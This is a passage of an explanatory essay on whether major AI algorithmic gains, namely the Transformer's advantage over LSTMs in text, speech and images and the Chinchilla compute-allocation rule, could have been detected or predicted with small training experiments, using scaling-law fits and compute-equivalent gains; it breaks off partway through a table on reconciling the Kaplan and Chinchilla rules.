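# Could the largest algorithmic gains in AI have been discovered with small experiments?

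## What does it mean for a gain to be discoverable in a small experiment?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have improved mainly because developers have trained them with more and more computation and researchers have found methods that get better results from the same amount. The best known of these methods is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 changed how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text, and mixture-of-experts lets a model use only part of its network for each word. Several of these methods improve a very large model far more than a small one. Could researchers have found them with only small experiments, or at least worked out how valuable they would become?

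The answer matters most for a future in which AI systems do AI research. If small experiments suffice, many such systems could keep improving AI quickly with a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement would make the AI researchers better and so speed up the next one, a feedback loop that forecasters call a *software intelligence explosion*. If the important methods can be discovered only in runs close in size to the largest ones, chips limit the pace no matter how many AI researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) points out that a company that can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest run can do a thousand of them with the compute that run takes. Whether companies can extrapolate this accurately is disputed, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*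 (2025) argues that they might. Experiments are already a large expense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only about 10% of its research compute spending in 2024. Much of the rest went to experiments and to generating data.

### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word pieces) in its training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the midpoints of the ranges Denain and Wu assume for chip use and rental prices, 10²⁰ FLOP takes about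 110 hours on one Nvidia H800 chip and costs about $250.

A *frontier run* is a training run among the largest of its day. The largest known by mid-2026 trained Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A *small experiment* uses at most a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, which is currently about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This limit is generous, since a run of that size would still cost over a million dollars at the same prices. Most of the experiments discussed below are far smaller.

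*Loss* is a model's error in predicting text, and lower is better. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats as equivalent. Loss describes the result of *pretraining*, the first long training on text. It leaves out *post-training*, the later stage that shapes behaviour and reasoning, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) stresses that models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities only when they learned from the same data. Loss is therefore a good measure for judging a new network design, but it can mislead when the dataset is new.

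Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a *scaling law* is a fitted formula for that fall. A simple version is

L(C) = E + K × C^(−a)

where C is compute and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a sets how fast the remainder shrinks. On a graph with logarithmic axes, that remainder is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper.

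Researchers compare two methods by how much compute the better one saves. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 2, as described in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat this gain as a function of compute. If f(C) is the gain at compute C, then the new method A′ using compute C/f(C) matches the old method A using compute C. The gain is *scale-invariant* when f(C) is about the same at every amount of compute, and *scale-dependent* when f(C) changes with compute, usually by growing. In Epoch AI's graphs of the idea, a scale-invariant gain shifts the whole line sideways and a scale-dependent gain changes its slope.

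### An invented example with two new methods

Suppose the old method follows the law L = 1.7 + (C/10²⁰)^(−0.06), and a researcher has two candidates to replace it.

The first, call it Shift, is twice as efficient at every scale. Its law is the old one with 2C in place of C. The second, call it Tilt, has a steeper exponent: L = 1.7 + (C/10²⁰)^(−0.09). Setting Tilt's loss equal to the old method's and solving for the compute gives a gain of

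f(C) = (C/10²⁰)^(1/3)

which is 1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 100 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's loss | Shift's loss | Tilt's loss | Tilt's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.018 | 2.965 | 3.214 | 0.22 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.848 | 2.801 | 2.930 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.700 | 2.659 | 2.700 | 1 |
| 10²² | 2.459 | 2.428 | 2.361 | 4.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.275 | 2.252 | 2.137 | 22 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.137 | 2.119 | 1.988 | 100 |

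A researcher who tests each method once, at 10²⁰ FLOP, finds Shift ahead of the old method by 0.04 and Tilt exactly level with it. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, Tilt looks worse than the old method, needing 4.6 times as much compute to do equally well. A researcher who chose on this evidence would keep Shift and drop Tilt, even though at 10²⁶ FLOP Shift reduces the compute needed only twofold and Tilt reduces it a hundredfold.

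Suppose the same researcher runs each method at both 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Between the two sizes, the reducible part of the loss (everything above 1.7) falls by 24% for both the old method and Shift, and by 34% for Tilt. Tilt has still not beaten the old method at either size, but its line is visibly steeper, and extending the lines shows that it is about to cross the old one. A third run at 10¹⁹ FLOP would let the researcher check whether the lines are straight.

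Whether two sizes are enough depends on how far apart they are and how noisy the measurements are. Suppose the true difference in exponents is 0.03 and chance moves each measured loss by about 0.01. If the sizes are a hundredfold apart, the researcher's estimate of the difference has a typical error of about 0.004, so the difference is easy to detect. If they are only a factor of two apart, the typical error is about 0.03, as large as the difference itself, so the researcher can't tell the exponents apart. Lourie and colleagues likewise expect that in real experiments a few well-separated sizes will be far more informative than many neighbouring ones.

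Forecast errors grow as the researcher extrapolates to more compute. If they misjudge Tilt's exponent by 0.004, the forecast gain at 10²⁶ FLOP could be anywhere from 65 to 150 instead of 100. If they misjudge it by 0.03, the forecast could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000.

Shift is easier to measure because, in principle, one size is enough. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this only helps a researcher who already knows the gain is constant, and nobody knows that at the start. A single comparison cannot distinguish a constant gain of 2 from one that is 2 at that size but grows to 1,000 or disappears at larger sizes. A researcher who cares about large models therefore has to vary the size whether or not the gain is constant.

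Real small runs also have a source of error that the example leaves out, which is the choice of settings such as the learning rate before training. Small models are sensitive to these settings. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many random settings and tried to fit a scaling law to the best results. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear, and with 256 it was accurate enough to extrapolate to a model of 268 million parameters. Few researchers try that many settings, so a good method may look bad at small scale only because its settings were poorly chosen. The search takes relatively little compute, though. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, and Lourie and colleagues estimate that a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute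 as 65,536 of them.

### Four senses of "discover"

People often mean different things when they say that small experiments could or could not have discovered a method. Discovering it may mean having the idea, detecting an advantage in small runs, predicting the size of the advantage in large runs, or confirming the advantage in a large run.

Having the idea may take no compute. It can come from theory, a problem in another field, or a failed experiment. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their benefits depend on compute, but they note that the label refers to the scale at which a method gives its full benefit. Researchers may well have found the method first in a smaller experiment. So even if an idea came from a small laboratory with a few chips, we can't conclude much about whether anyone there could have known how valuable it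 was.

To *detect* a gain is to see some advantage in small runs. A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to detect, because its growth rate depends on the slopes of the curves, while its visibility in a small run depends on where they cross. If Tilt kept its exponent but the crossing moved from 10²⁰ down to 10¹⁴ FLOP, the gain would still grow with the cube root of compute, but at 10¹⁸ FLOP Tilt would already be 22 times as efficient as the old method, which a student could hardly miss.

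Gundlach and colleagues measured a similar pair of curves. They trained Transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time), all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and fitted exponents of 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. At a loss that Transformers reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, their modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times less. The advantage grows steeply, but it is also obvious in tiny runs, at least to people who know in hindsight how to build and tune a good Transformer.

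To *predict* a gain means to use small runs to forecast its size in large ones. Tilt, in its original form, shows that a gain can be predicted without being detected. A researcher limited to 10²⁰ FLOP never sees it ahead, but can still forecast a hundredfold gain from the trend. The forecast depends on the line staying straight over the next six factors of ten in compute.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports such a forecast. A law fitted only to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters predicted the losses of models of 60 million to 600 million with a typical error of about 8%, compared with 5% on the models used for the fit. That error is small enough for a good forecast of one method's loss, but much too large for ranking two methods unless the errors for both happen to be in the same direction, because doubling efficiency in the invented example changes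 the loss by less than 2% at every size in the table.

The assumptions behind the fit can matter more than the data. Lourie and colleagues used small runs to compare two places for a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Pre-norm puts these layers before each block of computation, and post-norm puts them after it. Pre-norm improved faster over the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the extrapolated curves showed post-norm overtaking at some larger size, but when both designs shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead. The long-range extrapolation alone could not decide between the designs. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune, and the field had already settled on it too.

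Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total efficiency gain over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute is 3,360-fold. They also tested how much this estimate depends on the gap between the two exponents, while holding the curves to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Narrowing the gap by a quarter lowers the estimate to 485-fold, and widening it by a quarter raises it to 35,860-fold. Small runs therefore seem considerably better at showing that a method has the steeper slope than at predicting how large the resulting gain will be.

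*Confirming* a gain means checking it in a large run, which a small experiment cannot do by definition. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A chance result in the small experiment, or a trend that changes at larger scales, would be enough to produce that pattern. But needing a large run to confirm a method limits discovery much less than needing one to notice it would. A laboratory that can use small experiments to detect gains and predict how they will scale only has to confirm its few best candidates, perhaps several in the same run.

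A method is hard to discover in small experiments if it has no effect below some size. Tilt did worse than the old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the gap shrank as runs got larger, which was a clue that it might eventually win. If a method instead performs the same as the old one until 10²² FLOP and only then improves on it, smaller runs show neither an advantage nor a trend to extrapolate. Forethought suspects that training models to reason by rewarding correct answers is partly like this, because a model has to get some answers right before there is anything to reward.

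## Was the Transformer's advantage visible in small models?

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency that language models had gained by 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. On ordinary text, the Transformer's advantage is easy to see in very small models, but in some small experiments on speech and image recognition it did worse than other architectures. Even in translation, where it first succeeded, part of its lead came from comparison with weak competitors.

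### How an LSTM and a Transformer process text

An LSTM reads a text from left to right. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, and at each token it computes a new state from the previous one and the new token. Any information the network will use later has to be stored in that state. Because each state depends on the one before it, training on a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps.

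A Transformer has no running memory. For each token it computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of the other tokens to score how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote this operation for all tokens at once as

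softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. This is *self-attention*. In a language model, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero so that the network can't look at the word it has to predict.

Within a Transformer layer, no token's result depends on another token's result, so a chip can compute them all together as a few large matrix multiplications. This works in training because the whole text already exists, but a finished model still writes one token at a time. Self-attention also connects two distant tokens in a single step, whereas in an LSTM the information has to pass through every state in between. However, self-attention has to compare every token with every other. For n tokens and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer takes on the order of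 n²d operations and an LSTM layer nd², so self-attention takes fewer operations when n is smaller than d, as it usually was for sentences in translation.

Parallel processing shortens training by making fuller use of a chip that can do thousands of operations at once, but it does not reduce the number of operations. An advantage in training time is therefore different from an advantage in FLOP, and the early evidence mixes the two.

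### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of Transformer on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours, and the big one, with 213 million, took 3.5 days. They compared the models with earlier translation systems using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). The earlier systems included GNMT, Google's LSTM translator; ConvS2S, a convolutional network; and ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained models.

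| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Sanderson and colleagues derive a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 from these figures. For the lower number, they compare the base Transformer with the ConvS2S ensemble at 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ratio of 23. They label this FLOP figure English–French, but it is for English–German. For the upper number, they compare the big Transformer with the English–French ensemble, a ratio of 52.

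Both ratios probably overstate the Transformer's advantage, because they compare it with ensembles, which use a lot of extra compute to gain accuracy. The English–German ensemble used eight times as much compute as a single ConvS2S model and scored 1.2 points more. In German, the base Transformer outscored the single ConvS2S model with a third of its compute and the single GNMT model with a seventh. The ratio of 52 also depends on the big model's score of 41.8, but the body of the same paper gives 41.0, which would put the model slightly below the ensemble. Vaswani and colleagues calculated the FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and by a fixed speed for each type of chip, so the figure for a network that leaves its chips half idle includes operations that the chips never did.

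The 2017 results include some evidence from smaller models and datasets. A Transformer with 28 million parameters, less than half the size of the base model, scored 24.5 on development data, only slightly below the base model's 25.8. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a four-layer Transformer on only 40,000 sentences to parse English grammar. It scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network of the same general type.

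A year later, *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), from another Google team, showed how much of the Transformer's lead in translation had come from training technique. The team gave an LSTM translator several methods that the Transformer had used, such as layer normalisation and multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side. Their LSTM beat the big Transformer by 28.49 to 27.94 in German and by 41.00 to 40.73 in French. The two networks had about the same number of parameters, and the LSTM needed slightly fewer operations per sentence. The LSTM ran on 32 chips and the Transformer on 16 for roughly the same time, so the LSTM used 1.7 times as much chip time in German and twice as much in French.

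In 2018 a well-informed researcher could have concluded that the Transformer made better use of chips but was otherwise no better than a good LSTM. That conclusion would have held for short sentences and for an LSTM that already used attention to look back at the source text, but it did not hold for plain language modelling.

### The gain from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards

The most direct test on ordinary text is Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of small Transformers and LSTMs. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and both learned from C4, a large collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each model saw 40 tokens per parameter. For each design they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, in short runs with 5% of the normal amount of text, and fitted a curve that gave the best learning rate for every size. They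 then fitted a scaling law to the best losses at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, with an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both designs:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The gains of 7.9 and 29 given earlier apply at excess losses (loss minus 1.9) of 3.4 and 2.5, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

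The two laws give the gain at any budget. Suppose an LSTM has C FLOP. The Transformer reaches the same loss with a budget C′ that satisfies

86.2 × C′^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Solving for C′ gives about 4,200 × C^0.72, and the gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

The table uses this formula. Its times are based on a sustained rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per Nvidia H800 chip, which matches the rental prices given earlier.

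| Budget (FLOP) | Time on one H800 | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 40 seconds | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 11 hours | 49 | 220 |
| 10²² | 15 months | 340 | 3,200 |

The last two columns differ in which model's budget is fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that budget using 1/49 as much compute, while an LSTM would need 220 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with it. The second number is larger because the LSTM improves more slowly as compute increases. An estimate of the Transformer's gain therefore means little unless it is clear which model's budget is fixed.

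The published constants have only two or three significant digits, so the formula is approximate. At the two loss thresholds it gives 6.8 and 25, compared with the published 7.9 and 29. The higher rows are also extrapolations, because the largest Transformer in the experiment took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷, by the usual approximation of 6 operations per parameter and token. The published figure of 29 probably also involves extending the LSTM's line a little, since the line reaches the lower loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

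A run of 10¹⁷ FLOP takes 7 minutes on one chip at full speed, though an hour may be more realistic because tiny models use chips inefficiently. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, so a well-equipped university group could have done the same experiments when the Transformer was new. Each run would have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the ConvS2S ensemble for French.

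The two fitted lines cross at about 10¹³ FLOP. This is far below the range of the data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but any language model worth training uses far more compute than that.

### How much depends on hindsight

The Transformers in this experiment included improvements made after 2017, which might make the advantage look more obvious than it was then. Gundlach and colleagues partly tested this by building a "Retro" Transformer with four components replaced by older ones, including the activation function and the method of marking word positions. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro version, so the Retro version was still about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at the easier loss threshold. For an LSTM using 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Retro version's fitted line still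 implies an efficiency gain of about 40 times.

The tuning is harder to discount. The Retro Transformer had a carefully searched learning rate, which new designs rarely get. The LSTM had the same search. Its older recipe used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and turning this off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the LSTM's training carried error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder to learn connections across longer distances. Gundlach and colleagues also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single layer, but they found little research on how to scale LSTMs and accept that a much larger search might narrow the gap.

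Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the gap can be very sensitive to such choices. At the P100 speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed, the chips for Chen and colleagues' German LSTM could have done about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula gives a gain of around 70 at that budget, but Chen and colleagues found a gain of two at most. Translation is a different task, and their LSTM had attention, which may account for most of the difference. Still, it seems unwise to treat the 49 or the 340 in the table as a property of recurrent networks in general. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, by Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), adds to the doubt. It compared a Transformer for translation with a hybrid that was part LSTM, and the exponent for how loss falls with more data barely changed. This is weak evidence about pure LSTMs, though, because a hybrid keeps much of what makes a Transformer good.

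Recurrent networks have also improved since. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, performs competitively with Transformers built like Meta's Llama 2, while the compute it needs grows only linearly with the length of the text. The steep disadvantage is specific to pre-Transformer LSTMs, which are the right comparison for judging what researchers could have noticed at the time.

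The Transformer's advantage also depended on text length. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both designs on passages of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at each position. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use. This suggests that a small experiment using only very short passages could have missed most of the difference, however many models it included. The paper compares the designs by number of parameters, so it doesn't measure the gain in compute.

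### Speech, where the LSTM won at small sizes

The clearest real example of a method that starts behind and catches up comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) at Amazon trained LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next stretch of a recording. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the reducible part of the loss fell faster with compute for the Transformer, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss took 34 times as much compute for the Transformer and 64 times as much for the LSTM.

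By the same algebra, the Transformer's gain in speech grows roughly as C^0.15. A thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 3 in speech, compared with about 7 in text, where the exponent is 0.28. The advantage therefore started later in speech than in text and grew more slowly. A researcher comparing the two designs at one small size would have chosen the LSTM. Droppo and Elibol compared the slopes of the two designs' scaling curves and predicted that the Transformer would eventually be more efficient if the trends continued.

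The Transformer wins at small scale in only one of the two experiments, but its line is steeper in both. The experiments differ in data, loss function and tuning, so it is hard to say why the lines cross so much earlier in text.

### Images, where the amount of data decided the winner

The established design for image recognition was the convolutional network, which detects patterns in small neighbourhoods of an image and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into square patches and fed them to an almost unmodified Transformer as if they were words. Such a network has to learn from examples much of what is built into a convolutional network, such as the importance of neighbouring pixels.

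"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared Transformers with convolutional networks on random samples from JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a standard convolutional network called ResNet-50 did much better than a Transformer that used similar compute. With 90 million or more, the Transformer did better, and the same reversal occurred with a larger pair of networks. On the full collection, Transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

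The small experiments were misleading here because they used too little data, not too little compute. On the smaller samples, the Transformers overfitted, learning the training images too specifically to do well on new ones. On the full collection, they generally beat convolutional networks trained with the same amount of compute, including at the lower amounts tested. A laboratory with few chips could therefore have seen the advantage if it had a very large set of images, while one with many chips but only ImageNet, the public benchmark of 1.3 million images, would have found that convolutional networks did better.

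Within two months, even the shortage of data proved less important than it had seemed. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained one of the same Transformer designs on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, up from the roughly 78% that Dosovitskiy and colleagues got when they trained it from scratch on ImageNet. The improvement came from a better training recipe, including more use of altered copies of each image, and the run took less than three days on one machine. The earlier test had underrated the Transformer on small data because nobody yet knew how to train it well with so little data.

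Later work improved convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that well-designed ones matched or beat similar-sized Transformers after training on a large public dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional design from 2021 on about 4 billion images. It reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, and they estimated that a leading vision Transformer with 90.2% would have needed 120,000. They saw no strong evidence that Transformers do better in a fair comparison. If they are right, the large experiments of 2020 also exaggerated the Transformer's advantage, because the convolutional networks in them were not the best available.

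### Which kinds of discovery were possible

Coming up with the Transformer did not require a large training run. LSTM translation models already used attention, and other researchers had applied self-attention to reading comprehension and summarisation. Vaswani and colleagues credit their co-author Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the recurrent part with self-attention.

Small runs could also detect the Transformer's advantage in text. Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that limits on compute may stop researchers from finding scale-dependent gains because these can look modest in small models. Their own LSTM comparison is a poor example of this, because the sevenfold or eightfold compute saving around 10¹⁶ FLOP is large, and each of the other changes they tested in small models saved less than a factor of two. Their warning applies better to speech, and to images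 when the dataset is small.

Small experiments could have shown that the Transformer's gain was growing, but not how large it would become. The slopes for text differ by 0.026, and the statistical error on each is 0.001 or less, so a few days of small runs would have been enough to detect the growth. If statistical error were the only uncertainty, those runs would also have allowed a close forecast of the gain's size. An error of 0.001 in the LSTM's exponent changes the gain at 10²² FLOP by only about 16%, if the line keeps its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. But differences in tuning and in the choice of LSTM matter far more, as the translation results show, and a researcher in 2017 could not have learned from small runs whether to expect a gain of tens or of thousands. Vaswani and colleagues reported better results from bigger Transformers but did not fit a scaling law, which might have answered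 the question.

Only large models could confirm that the Transformer scales, and by 2020 developers had trained Transformers with more than 100 billion parameters without seeing the improvement level off. But none of the comparisons above includes an LSTM anywhere near that size, so the gain of several hundredfold at 10²² FLOP is still an extrapolation from models that train in minutes.

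## Could the Chinchilla scaling rule have been found with small runs?

The Chinchilla rule specifies how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Unlike the Transformer, it doesn't change the network. It replaced an earlier rule that came from small runs and turned out to be badly wrong for large models. There is good evidence that small runs misled the field for two years, and also that more careful small runs would have given the right answer from the start.

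### Two rules for dividing a budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a model of 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. Extra text stops helping much if the model is too small, while a model that is too large gets too little text to set its parameters well. The best size lies in between, and researchers usually assume that it grows as a power of compute, N ∝ C^a. The amount of text must then grow as C^(1−a).

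Kaplan and colleagues estimated a in 2020 from Transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their rule was

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C/8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this rule and built very large models, nearly all trained on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion.

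At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated a in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss plotted against size then forms a valley, and they located its lowest point by fitting a parabola. This *IsoFLOP* method gave 0.49. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses,

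L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the cost of a finite model and the third is the cost of finite text. The best size under this formula grows with exponent β/(α + β), which came out at 0.46. They concluded that model and text should grow in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter at any scale.

### How much compute the better rule saves

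Gundlach and colleagues derived a compute-equivalent gain M(C) for switching from the first rule to the second. They treat the fitted formula as the truth, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Kaplan's rule turns a budget C into a model size and a number of tokens:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these into the formula gives the loss L that a developer following Kaplan's rule would get. A developer who divides compute in the best way reaches the same loss with only 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. Dividing C by this amount gives

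M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, the two terms in the bracket are 0.31 and 0.63, so Kaplan's rule gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.94 = 2.63. The best division reaches the same loss with 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so M is 1.2.

The table also gives M with the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained by refitting Hoffmann and colleagues' data.

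| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | M(C), original constants | M(C), refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 67 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 0.15 | 14 | 6.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.12 | 18 | 7.8 |

The two rules agree at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, in the middle of the range where a university group might experiment. Even at 10²⁰ FLOP, their losses differ by only 0.01 to 0.03, while Kaplan and colleagues reported that repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.05, so nobody could have detected the gain by trying each rule once at that scale. The gain becomes clear only at larger scales, so researchers using small runs could have found it only by accurately forecasting how the best model size grows with compute.

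The larger values of M probably exaggerate what developers gained, partly because Gundlach and colleagues leave out a factor of two. The C in Kaplan's rule is the theoretical minimum compute for reaching a loss, and training at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommended takes twice as much. With the original constants, including this factor lowers M from 3.7 to 2.2 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and from 18 to about 9 at 10²⁴. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have included it, because doing so reproduces the model size of 4.68 billion parameters that they attribute to Kaplan's rule at 10²¹ FLOP.

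The other reason is that developers did not fully follow Kaplan's rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that GPT-3 used 1.7 tokens per parameter and Google's PaLM 1.44, and describes this as close to Kaplan's recommendation. Taken literally, though, the rule gives well under one token per parameter at those budgets. Gopher used about 1.1. Given Gopher's actual size and text, the fitted formula implies that the best division would have needed about a quarter of its compute with the original constants, or half with the refitted ones. The real saving at that scale was therefore probably between twofold and fourfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a similar range by comparing the lowest losses predicted by each team's own formula, with a gain of 1.75 for models like GPT-2 and 4 for models like PaLM.

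### Why the first rule was wrong

Two groups independently identified the main problem in 2024. Several choices in the 2020 experiments had distorted the results for small models much more than for larger ones, which tilted the fitted line.

One of these choices was to leave out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues did this for a sensible reason: without them, models of different depths fell on a single neat curve. But the table makes up most of a very small model and almost none of a large one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted the relationship to the models in the Chinchilla study:

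total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number without embeddings. By this formula, a model with 10 million other parameters has about as many again in its embeddings, while for a model with 10 billion the embeddings add only 1%.

To test whether this could explain the discrepancy, Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula as true and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models of Kaplan's sizes. They analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. So the same law can produce either rule, depending on which parameters the researcher counts and how small the models are.

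In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result by training models, then corrected one thing at a time. They used two datasets and 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Training set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.84 | 0.86 |
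| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
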